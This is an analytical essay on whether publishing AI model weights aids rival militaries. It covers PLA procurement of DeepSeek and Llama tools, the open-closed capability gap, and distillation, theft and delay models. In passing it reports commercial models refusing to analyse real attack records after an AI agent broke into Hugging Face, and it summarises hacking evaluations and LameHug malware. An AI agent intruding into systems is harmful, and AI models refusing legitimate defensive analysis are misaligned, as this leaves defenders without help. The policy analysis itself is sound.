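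Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that the researchers had achieved much. She called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens that developers use to train a model. But her comparison leaves out the trillion tokens that Llama-13B had already trained on, and ChatBIT started with everything Llama-13B had learned from them. If each military record was 500 tokens long, the researchers supplied 50 million tokens, one for every 20,000 that Meta had supplied. Pineau was probably still right that they achieved little, because 100,000 records can teach a model military vocabulary and the form of a good answer but do little for its ability to reason.

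Meta also dismissed the model as outdated. This reflects a broader argument that an old, small American model adds nothing to a country with strong models of its own. When the paper appeared, the first Llama was 16 months old and Chinese developers had published several models of similar size. In October 2024 a research institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms manufacturer, applied for a patent on an intelligence model built from ChatGLM, which was developed by Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu.

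The argument that the weights were outdated is good for 2024 but weaker for 2023, when the ChatBIT researchers presumably chose their model. They picked an American one even though, as Cheung reports, Chinese specialists complained that Llama was trained on too little Chinese text and had little military knowledge. The researchers must have thought it was the best free model they could run. The argument also defends only the release of old models, so a company that published the world's best model could not use it.

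### Radar jamming and patents

Two other projects used Llama for tasks closer to combat. Researchers at AVIC, China's state aircraft manufacturer, had Llama 2 choose the settings for jamming an enemy radar, while a second program, which learned by trial and error, adjusted the jamming from moment to moment. In simulation, the combination raised the researchers' score for successful jamming by 25 to 31 per cent, according to Cheung. That score doesn't measure how many more aircraft would survive. Norinco researchers explored using a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 to control simulated troops in war games. Neither paper reports a test on real equipment.

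Patents need even more caution. Haver found several in which PLA institutes propose using language models to summarise foreign news, process satellite images or extract events from text. She judges that the PLA and Chinese arms firms have "very likely" built tools on foreign and domestic models. But one of the applications, from the Academy of Military Science's Systems Engineering Institute, refers to Gopher, Chinchilla and Sparrow, which Google DeepMind never released. The inventors can't have run these models, so the references are evidence only of what they had read about. Haver doesn't vouch for the technical claims, and she warns that people who sell such tools have a motive to exaggerate.

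### The turn to Chinese models

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning tasks. The PLA took it up quickly. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of procurement documents from six months of that year in which the PLA sought tools built on DeepSeek's models. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders, but only one that named Qwen, Alibaba's model family.

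*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026), by McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from three years. In November 2026, the US House Select Committee on China and the House Homeland Security Committee published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes the purchasing records in that report.

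| Date | Who | Model | Task | Document | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | National University of Defense Technology | Llama 2, Code Llama | Processing satellite images | Patent application | Haver |
| October 2024 | PLA | Zhipu's GLM | Local use on a military office network | Tender | IANS |
| March 2025 | PLA unit in Anhui Province | DeepSeek | Range for practising cyberattacks | Tender | McFaul and Bresnick |
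| May 2025 | PLA research laboratory | DeepSeek 70B, Qwen 32B | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling | Tender for 16 Nvidia H100 chips | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | PLA unit | DeepSeek | Translation, flight-path analysis, comparing images | Tender | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | PLA | Qwen, DeepSeek | Servers for a command information system | Tender | IANS |
| May 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | Writing software and building agents without internet access | Request for comments | IANS |
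| July 2026 | PLA | DeepSeek or Qwen | Drafting and checking medical records | Tender | IANS |

Other undated requests include a DeepSeek-based system to control a group of unmanned vehicles and another for "psychological attack". The congressional committees also cite a 10 July notice for a cyber range with "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". The Anhui unit used the same two phrases in 2025, so the two notices may concern one project and could be mistaken for separate cases.

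Most of this is staff work: translating, searching, summarising and filling in forms. It needs a competent model that runs on the army's own servers, and by 2025 a Chinese buyer could choose from several.

The break with American weights was less complete than the models' names suggest. DeepSeek made its best-known 70-billion-parameter model by training Meta's Llama 3.3 on R1's answers. The laboratory that asked for "DeepSeek-70B" in May 2025 was therefore probably asking for Meta's weights, improved by DeepSeek's further training.

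### How far the PLA has got

Cheung and Lau note that the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months. If 50 of those mentioned DeepSeek, that would be one in 90,000. The site covers all kinds of purchases, and the PLA can buy secret systems elsewhere, so the share is a poor measure of DeepSeek's importance to the PLA. Still, it suggests that in 2025 the PLA was trying out language models and had not yet equipped the whole force with them.

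There are a few signs of use beyond the tender stage. Haver reports that a Chinese contractor claims to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources. A senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek. That is the nearest thing in these records to routine use in weapons development, but he praised the model's potential and named no result.

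The most prominent example is the P60, a Norinco vehicle that reportedly drives itself on combat-support missions at 50 kilometres an hour. Norinco unveiled it in February 2025, only weeks after R1 appeared, and said DeepSeek powered it. This was a seller's demonstration, and Norinco has not explained publicly what the language model does on board, so the P60 is weak evidence for Anthropic's claim that a state can field new AI in "weeks, not years". A language model is an odd choice for steering, and a firm in a hurry could attach a chat system to a vehicle that already drove itself and advertise the combination.

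Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-powered system assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a task they said would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this, and the figures are strange. They give human planners about 17 seconds per scenario, which is too little time to assess a battle. The system would have had under five milliseconds per scenario, while a model that writes 50 tokens a second needs 20 milliseconds for a single token. The researchers could have run a great many copies at once, but more likely an ordinary simulation program did most of the calculating and DeepSeek helped set it up or explain the results.

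Some Chinese enthusiasm for DeepSeek's models rests on mistakes about their size. Cheung and Lau cite a study that describes DeepSeek as an eighth the size of GPT-4 and therefore small enough for drones. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size, and R1's 671 billion parameters would need about 336 gigabytes at half a byte each, five times the memory of the largest Jetson Orin. Researchers at the PLA's Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy saw that R1 was too big for small vehicles and suggested the "more compact" V3 instead, but DeepSeek built R1 from V3 and the two are the same size. The researchers may have been thinking of the smaller models that DeepSeek released alongside R1.

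The same paper reported more serious problems: the model's tactical advice was sometimes unstable, and it assigned targets too aggressively. Other defence institutes reported that response times varied, that results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain, and that their tests were too small to be conclusive. PLA researchers have also warned that they lack text to train intelligence models on, partly because it is difficult to use state secrets for training. These complaints are more believable than the reported successes, because the researchers had little to gain from making them.

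*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 on command, intelligence and targeting. CSET notes that China favours prototypes and short purchasing timelines, so a tender may lead to a working trial sooner than it would in the United States. But McFaul and Bresnick concede that public tenders don't support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted. The congressional committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

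The PLA has clearly tried to put published weights to use, and it has the money, contractors and servers to keep trying. Whether it fights better as a result is unknown. This evidence makes the third premise plausible for China but does not prove it.

### Russia, Iran and armed groups

The clearest case of hostile use comes from Russia and involves a Chinese model. In July 2025 CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described LameHug, malware emailed to Ukrainian officials. The program used Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Coder to write commands for gathering information about the infected computer and copying its documents. CERT-UA attributed the malware, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a hacking group that Western governments tie to Russian military intelligence.

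This was a real operation, and an outside body examined the program, so it is better evidence than any Chinese tender. But the model's task was quite easy, since hackers have written such commands by hand for decades. The attackers also didn't run the weights themselves. Their malware sent requests to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and could have refused them.

Recorded Future reported in September 2025 that CopyCop, a Russian propaganda network of fake news sites, was writing articles with uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 on its own servers. Running the models itself removed the risk of an American AI company closing its accounts. Russian strike drones reportedly use published models too, but small ones for image recognition.

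Most of the publicly known Iranian cases involve closed models. In January 2025 Google reported that Iranian hackers were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among the state-backed groups it tracked. Nobody can track the use of downloaded weights this way, so a lack of reports about Iranian or non-state use is weak evidence that it isn't happening. A model of ChatBIT's size needs about 6.5 gigabytes, so a militia could run one on a good laptop and leave no trace. The militia could use it to translate, write propaganda and get help with code, but it could probably do all of this with a commercial chatbot until the company noticed.

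### What would the PLA have built without published weights?

Publishing weights matters only if a rival would otherwise have had a worse model. For ChatBIT, the alternative was probably ChatGLM or another Chinese model of the time. The researchers might have ended up with a somewhat worse system or taken a few months longer, but they could still have built a military question-answering system.

They could also have learned from closed American models. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (2026) reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, including research compiled by the Jamestown Foundation, and found that distillation was widespread among researchers linked to the PLA. Researchers at Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5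 summarize software code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and ran that model entirely on military networks. Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the arms industry, used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a system that monitors social media. Anthropic says it doesn't offer Claude commercially in China.

Distillation only partly replaces access to a model's weights. The copy learns selected skills and usually remains weaker than the original, whose developer can cut off access if it notices the distillation. The researchers also need a smaller model to train, and the easiest way to get one is to download a published model. Removing every published model would therefore hurt PLA researchers more than removing only the American ones, which would leave them DeepSeek and Qwen.

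Chinese developers can supply their own army without publishing anything. An American State Department spokesperson told Reuters that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to Chinese military and intelligence operations, though the department gave no details. IANS reports that people associated with a bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force visited Zhipu's headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The congressional committees had "moderate confidence" that this was a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not report what anyone discussed. If DeepSeek had kept its weights private, the PLA could still have asked it for a copy. The DeepSeek tenders are therefore good evidence of what the PLA wants from language models, but they do little to show that it benefits when a company in a rival country publishes weights.

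The PLA is unlikely to advertise its best hacking tools or war plans on a public website, so its use of published weights may go well beyond what the tenders show. But contractors want sales and academics want grants, so their public claims are probably more impressive than the systems behind them. Reuters could not establish whether manufacturers had built all the products in the patents and tenders it reviewed.

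### What another American release would add

Before 2025, a PLA researcher looking for a good language model to adapt might have chosen between Llama and a weaker Chinese model. Today the researcher already has DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi, so a new American release would help only to the extent that it is better than those models. The PLA would gain close to nothing from an American model no better than Kimi K3.

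The PLA would probably use a clearly superior American model, at least for research. There would be political pressure against it, since many PLA tenders require domestic technology and Chinese officials praise "algorithmic sovereignty", or independence from Western models. Chinese military authors also worry about hidden manipulation in open models, and would probably worry more about American ones. But PLA researchers have sought American chips despite the same pressure. Over two years the National University of Defense Technology and seven universities close to the defence industry filed 35 patent applications that mention Nvidia's A100 chip, which Washington restricts, and 15 that mention Huawei's Ascend. Colleagues of these researchers also used GPT-3.5 and Claude when those models suited them.

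The PLA would value a model's weights more than access to the same model over the internet, because military networks are often isolated. The May 2026 request required all four Chinese model families to work without an internet connection. A closed American model can't meet that condition, though a weaker model distilled from it can. Publishing the weights would let the PLA run the full model on its own machines.

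Better weights would hardly improve a system that drafts medical records, but they could matter for the cyber ranges and for agents that write software, where the strongest models can complete attacks that weaker ones cannot. The ranges are for training, but a model that attacks well there could also help in a real intrusion, and the army could use it without new vehicles or aircraft. The tenders since 2025 therefore suggest that an American frontier release would help the PLA first in hacking, and much later, if at all, in its autonomous weapons.

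## How much time does withholding weights buy?

An American frontier release would help the PLA only until it could have gotten an equally good model elsewhere. The fourth premise is that this would take a long time. Nobody can observe that wait directly, but several groups measure something close to it, the open-closed gap, which is how many months the best open-weight model lags behind the best closed one. Their estimates since late 2025 range from three to eight months.

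### Measuring the gap

From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model in the world, according to the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI compared models using its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, it measured the time since the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model.

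"Not significantly better" is a lenient test. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from randomly resampled test results. It counted an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If the open model must score higher outright, the average gap grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI published on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model that Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so K2.6 was at least five months behind by the strict test. But each score has a margin of error of several points, which the lenient test takes into account.

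The gap also grows between open releases. If an open model matches the frontier from 100 days before its release, and no better open model follows for 60 days, the gap reaches 160 days before it shrinks again. Epoch averages the gap over time, which gives a larger number than comparing only release dates.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the gap by comparing release dates, and only for hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, examines GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in June. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On simulated company networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI has few such networks and treats that result as weaker evidence. In its 2025 tests, the gap was six to ten months.

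More recent estimates differ on whether the gap is still narrowing. Earlier in 2026, CAISI, the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used Epoch's separate index for hacking and found the best open model of October 2026, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. In December, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

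| Measured by | What | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability since January 2023 | Best at each date | 3 months |
| CAISI, 2026 | Nine tests in five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability since January 2026 | Best at each date | 4 months (6 by the strict test) |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
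| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to tests whose questions are public, and Epoch suspects that makers of open models do more of this. CAISI used two tests that developers could not have seen. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and suggests that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. But it also notes that test results may overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosting firms, some of which may run them badly.

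The gap was wider a few years ago. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.

All these figures measure how long ago the closed frontier passed the level that open models have now reached, not how long open models will need to reach today's best. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) illustrates the difference with GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on a widely used index. A closed model had reached that score 3.4 months earlier, but by the time GLM-5.2 matched it, the best closed model scored 60. If progress were steady, the two lags would be equal. After a sudden jump at the frontier, the wait may be much longer than the measured gap. AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon open models will repeat the jumps that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

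### What a few months mean for hacking

Kimi K3 made the gap between American and Chinese models look almost closed. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. K3 then beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a test of web page design. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* notes that OpenAI had launched its model only seven days earlier.

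A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of K3's hacking, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It covers 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The best American models could use 20 of the flaws on average to run any program on the victim's computer, the most serious result such a flaw allows, while K3 could use none. In the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

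K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times. An attacker can make up for some of this by trying again. To be 90 per cent sure of at least one success, he needs 22 attempts if each has a 10 per cent chance of working, but only two if each has a 70 per cent chance. The weaker model is enough if failed attempts take few resources and nobody notices them. If a failure sets off an alarm, needing 22 attempts instead of two could determine whether the attack succeeds.

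For some tasks, the gap between open and closed models no longer matters. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security patches into working attacks before users received the patched version, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. A rival that wants to do this already has an adequate open model, and a better American one would add at most speed or reliability.

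### Why past releases don't settle the question

On AISI's tests, which began in 2023, the most capable models have always been closed. Some Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but those have not been the best in the world. Leading American companies have published weaker models than the ones they sell. In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 140.8 on Epoch's index. OpenAI's o3, on sale since April, scored 147.3, and GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss, scored 150. Meta, once the leading American publisher of open models, never released the weights of its largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and its newer Muse Spark is closed.

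Companies withhold the weights of their best models partly because a free copy would compete with the paid service and partly because they worry about misuse. Nobody has seen what happens when a company gives away the world's best model. Meta's releases and DeepSeek's R1 made good models widely available, but rivals could already buy or imitate something better, so these releases are poor evidence of whether a frontier release would be harmless or disastrous.

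The published gaps also leave out unreleased models. Epoch warns that its figure may be too small because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety or competitive reasons. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, and open models match it four months after it goes on sale, the company's engineers have had a seven-month lead. The armed forces share that lead only if the company gives them early access.

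### Training a comparable model

A rival can train its own model, and this takes less computation when another developer has done it first. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2 in January 2026. Its estimate for GPT-5, which scored 150 five months earlier, is eleven times as high, though Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Moonshot could use methods that others had since developed or published, and it knew what level was achievable.

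This route depends on chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Zhipu allegedly postponed releases after Washington tightened its rules on Chinese firms renting chips in other Asian countries. DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips instead. A chip shortage probably slows followers less than anyone trying to overtake the leader, because followers can wait until a given level of capability becomes cheap to reach.

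### Distillation

A developer can distil a better model by sending it questions through ordinary customer accounts and training its own model on the answers. If the better model writes out its reasoning, the developer's model can learn the steps as well as the result.

American laboratories accused Chinese ones of doing this on an industrial scale in 2026, and within a week of K3's appearance the White House had repeated the accusation and hinted at banning American companies from using Chinese models, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress, Tom's Hardware reports. Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because the evidence is in the American companies' customer records and the Chinese companies' training data.

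The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did so badly on the hardest attacks in testing. This is plausible because the American models on sale have safeguards meant to refuse requests for help with such attacks, so a developer copying them would get few good answers to learn from. But a model that Moonshot had trained entirely on its own, with fewer chips, would probably also have fallen short on the hardest tasks.

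American companies now hide more of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic described new defences in October. Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months in September. Tom's Hardware thinks these measures and the chip shortage could together widen it to as much as nine months, but doesn't separate their effects. Raschka's figure of 93 days for K3.1 Pro in December shows no widening so far, though a lack of chips or answers would take some months to affect finished models.

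Distillation can start only when a company sells access to its model. A company that keeps a model to itself, or limits it to a few vetted customers, delays distillation much more than one that sells access to everyone and withholds only the weights. For this purpose, a closed model that anyone can query is already partly open, though supporters and opponents of release both tend to treat "closed" as a single condition.

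### Theft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in 2024 that rival states would steal closed models anyway. Meta had an interest in this argument because it was publishing its Llama models, but weak security at AI companies was a common worry. That year, a RAND report on securing model weights graded defences by the attackers they could withstand, from amateurs to the best-equipped state agencies.

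The size of the file is not much of an obstacle to stealing a model's weights. A thief sending K3's 1.4 terabytes at a gigabit a second, roughly the speed of a good office connection, would need about three hours. If he had to send them at a hundredth of that speed to avoid being noticed, he would need 13 days. Limiting and monitoring outgoing traffic is therefore a cheap defence, though it would not stop an employee who could walk out with a hard drive.

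Zuckerberg's argument depends on theft being both likely and quick, and nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows whether it is. A government that had stolen a frontier model would keep the theft secret, so the published gaps would not reflect it. It could also steal a model before the company put it on sale. The PLA's public requests for DeepSeek tools suggest that ordinary units have nothing better, but a secret cyber unit might have something better.

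### A release from somewhere else

Russia and Iran depend most on other countries' releases. Moonshot began selling K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, which gave every government a model it could adapt and run offline. But running it well takes far more AI chips than just fitting the weights in memory. Moonshot recommends at least 64, linked together.

An army or militia without a data centre has to wait longer than one with a data centre, because it needs a smaller model. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year.

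This supply may not last. @IT reports that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown, and that the reasons for the delay have become more commercial. Moonshot attached stricter terms to K3 than to its predecessor, and Alibaba limits commercial use of its largest published model. A company worried about lost sales could stop publishing weights altogether. That would hurt Russia and Iran far more than China, because China's army can ask the company for a copy.

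### Commey's model

Most arguments about release mention these routes one at a time. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, puts them into one formula.

Suppose a company withholds a model, and a rival is looking for a substitute good enough for some particular job. Commey assumes that the rival's chance of getting one in the next day is always the same, however long it has already waited. If substitutes arrive at a rate of L per year, the chance that the rival still has nothing after t years is

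exp(−L × t)

and the average wait is 1/L years. If the company publishes the weights instead, the rival has the capability for certain from the first day. The release therefore raises the rival's chance of having it at time t from 1 − exp(−Lt) to 1, an increase of exp(−Lt). Multiplied by the usefulness of the capability, that is what the release adds.

Commey's baseline for a sophisticated adversary is L = 0.95, which he calls illustrative. The average wait is then just over a year, and one year after release the rival still gains exp(−0.95), or about 39 per cent, of the capability. If the average wait is instead Epoch's four months, L is 3 and the gain after a year is exp(−3), or about 5 per cent.

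| Average wait for a substitute | L | Gain after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.6 months | 0.95 | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| 8 months | 1.5 | 47% | 22% | 5% |
| 6 months | 2 | 37% | 14% | 2% |
| 4 months | 3 | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |

When a rival has several independent routes, their rates add up. If its own training has a rate of 1.2 a year, other people's releases 1.0, distillation 0.6 and theft 0.2, the total is 3 a year and the average wait is four months. Perfect protection against theft would lower the total to 2.8 and lengthen the wait by about nine days. Stopping distillation as well would lengthen it to about five and a half months. These rates are invented, but whatever the numbers, closing a slow route adds little to the wait while a fast one stays open.

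Commey is mainly interested in whom the delay hurts. He gives small defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain free software, a rate of 0.70, because they cannot steal a model or run a distillation campaign. After a year, a release adds 50 per cent of the capability for them, compared with 39 per cent for the adversary. If the adversary already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model hurts the defenders without hindering the adversary. But criminals with few other routes to the capability would gain almost all of it from a release, and their gain may outweigh the defenders'.

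Commey then compares four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards came out best in 44 per cent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by release in 31 per cent, keeping the model closed in 18 per cent, and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7 per cent. With a wider range of assumptions, keeping the model closed came out best in 32 per cent. Commey says these shares are not probabilities. They depend heavily on the ranges he chose, and he writes that the evidence does not yet determine the rate L for any real adversary.

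### Where the model fits rivalry between states badly

The constant rate is the easiest assumption to question. A laboratory that needs four months to train a comparable model will not have one after a month, yet with L = 3 the formula gives it a 22 per cent chance of having one by then. If the delay were exactly four months every time, a release would add the whole capability for four months and nothing afterwards. Under the formula, it would add 47 per cent of the capability after three months and 22 per cent after six. Both total four months' use of the model, but the difference in timing would matter to a government deciding whether to release weights during a crisis.

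Commey also treats capability as fixed, but frontier models keep improving. If a company publishes one model and withholds the next, its rivals catch up for a few months before the gap reopens. If it publishes every model, the gap stays near zero. On current figures, withholding a single model therefore delays rivals by four months, while withholding every model keeps them permanently about four months behind.

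Commey ranks the policies by adding up benefits and harms for society as a whole, as a single well-meaning planner would. China and the United States share no such planner. The US government may count a gain for Chinese hospitals as neutral and a gain for Chinese hackers as a loss, even if the world is better off on balance.

The model also omits how rivals respond to each other, because each side chooses its effort separately. If American companies published their best models, Chinese companies might spend less on training their own, and would then be further behind if the Americans stopped publishing. If American companies keep their models closed, the Chinese government has more reason to finance alternatives. The routes aren't independent either, since a chip shortage slows both a laboratory's own training and its training on answers distilled from other models.

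Finally, the model assumes that a substitute is either adequate or not. K3 occasionally finished the simulated network but could not fully exploit any of the Chrome flaws, so it gives a rival a substitute for only some kinds of hacking. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic's fortune. Yet PLA units were ordering tools built on DeepSeek in 2025, so a model that is useless to a software company may still be adequate for an army's clerical work.

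### Months of lead and years of adoption

It is tempting to conclude that a lead of four months in models disappears in an adoption lag of two years. That is too quick, because both sides have a lag. If each army starts work on a model the day it gets one, then

leader's head start = open-closed gap + rival's adoption lag − leader's adoption lag

The table assumes a gap of four months. A negative number means that the rival fields the capability first.

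| Leader's lag | Rival's lag | Head start if weights stay private | Head start if the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 24 months | 4 months | 0 |
| 24 months | 36 months | 16 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 24 months | −8 months | −12 months |
| 1 month | 1 month | 4 months | 0 |

Publishing the weights loses the leader four months in every row, and a long lag only delays that loss. But the two states' lags can differ by a year or more, which matters more than the four-month gap. In the third row, the leader has the better model but its rival fields one first, whether or not the leader's companies publish their weights. A government worried about losing four months could gain more by fielding the models it already has a year sooner.

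Commey also allows for a delay of up to nine months between release and use. If we put nine months into his formula with L = 3, the total gain from a release shrinks from four months to about 13 days, because he assumes that the rival can use a substitute as soon as it arrives but must wait to use the published model. An army would have to integrate the substitute too, so the formula in this section is more accurate for armed forces.

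The first three rows describe an army that starts from nothing. An army that has already built its servers, data links and procedures around DeepSeek could switch to a better model much faster. The PLA's request of May 2026, which covered four Chinese model families, suggests that its buyers want models to be interchangeable. Hackers need even less preparation, so they belong in the last row. A four-month delay matters in their case, because scaling01 estimates that the length of software task AI can complete doubles about every four months. A model four months behind would therefore handle tasks half as long, and one eight months behind a quarter as long.

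### If AI speeds up AI research

The strongest argument for guarding even a short lead is that AI systems may take over AI research, as Aschenbrenner and others expect. Suppose a company trains a model that can do this, and the company's progress becomes ten times faster. A rival four months behind would still reach the same point four months later, but by then the leader would have made 40 months of progress at the old speed.

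Publishing that first model would let the rival start at once, but its speed would depend on its chips. If it had as many chips as the leader, it could keep pace and no gap would open. If it had only enough to double its old speed, it would make eight months of progress while the leader made 40, leaving a gap of 32 months instead of 40. Chip controls would therefore preserve most of the lead even after a release, but the release would still give the rival progress that it would not make in four months of ordinary waiting.

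There are good reasons to doubt the tenfold figure. Research needs experiments, which take chips and time however clever the researchers are, and a rival learns a lot just from knowing that something works. The leader would also have to use its lead before the rival caught up. Four months is long enough for hacking and intelligence work, which could matter a great deal in a war, but not for building the satellites and interceptors that a decisive advantage would require.

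The 2026 rates would probably change too. A company with a model like this might not sell access to it, which would end distillation, and other countries' companies would have nothing comparable to publish. Theft would then be the quickest way for rivals to get such a model, and their governments would put far more effort into it. Withholding the model could delay rivals by much more than four months if the company's security held, and by almost no time if it failed. The developer would also have to recognise what it had built before publishing the weights.

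## Why do companies publish weights, and who bears the military cost?

A company that keeps its best weights private may give its own state a few months' lead over rivals, but nobody pays the company for that lead. Whether the company publishes its weights depends mainly on how it earns money.

### What a company gains from a free model

Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising, so it could afford to give away the kind of model that other companies sold. According to Fortune (2025), Zuckerberg said in 2024 that Meta's business did not rely on selling access to models and that releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Llama threatened companies like OpenAI, which charge for access. If customers can get a model nearly as good for the cost of running it, the seller has to cut its price or stay well ahead. Economists call this commoditising a rival's product.

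Jewish World Review reports that Meta hired a new research team and turned to models that it could keep private and charge for. Muse Spark, released in April 2026, was closed. In August Meta published weights again with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. Its engineers compressed Glimmer to under 20 gigabytes so that it could run on a personal computer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

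In October, Meta also published the weights of a version of Muse Spark with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, gave security and performance as reasons, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

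Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so every firm that downloads a model is a possible customer. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic, both big buyers, are trying to depend less on Nvidia, partly by building their own chips. Smaller firms that run open models could become its main customers. Alibaba has a similar motive because it rents out servers. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission on China, counts more than 100,000 models that developers have derived from Alibaba's Qwen. Some of those developers will need servers. Luong also notes that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, so a Chinese company gives up less revenue at home by publishing weights.

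OpenAI probably released gpt-oss to attract developers who want to run a model on their own machines. They couldn't do that with ChatGPT and might otherwise have chosen Qwen or DeepSeek. OpenAI gave up few sales, because it released GPT-5, a clearly better closed model, two days later. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, similarly interprets Meta's August release as a way to get its AI onto hardware that Meta doesn't control.

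Many American and European firms would also hesitate to send confidential documents to a server run by a Chinese company such as Moonshot. If the weights are public, these firms can run the model themselves or rent it from a cloud company they already trust. Hugging Face ran a Chinese model itself in July 2026, after an AI agent broke into its systems. Commercial models refused to analyse the attack because the records contained real attack code, as Commey recounts, so the staff used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on their own machines, without any outside model provider seeing the records.

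Publishing weights has not stopped Moonshot from making money. Its annual recurring revenue passed $100 million in March 2026, about a month after it released Kimi K2.5, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026), which relies on unnamed sources. Moonshot's servers were so busy that some companies offered tens of millions of dollars to secure capacity. Few customers can afford to run the much larger K3 themselves, so Moonshot is seeking a share of the revenue American cloud companies make from it, Outlook Business reports.

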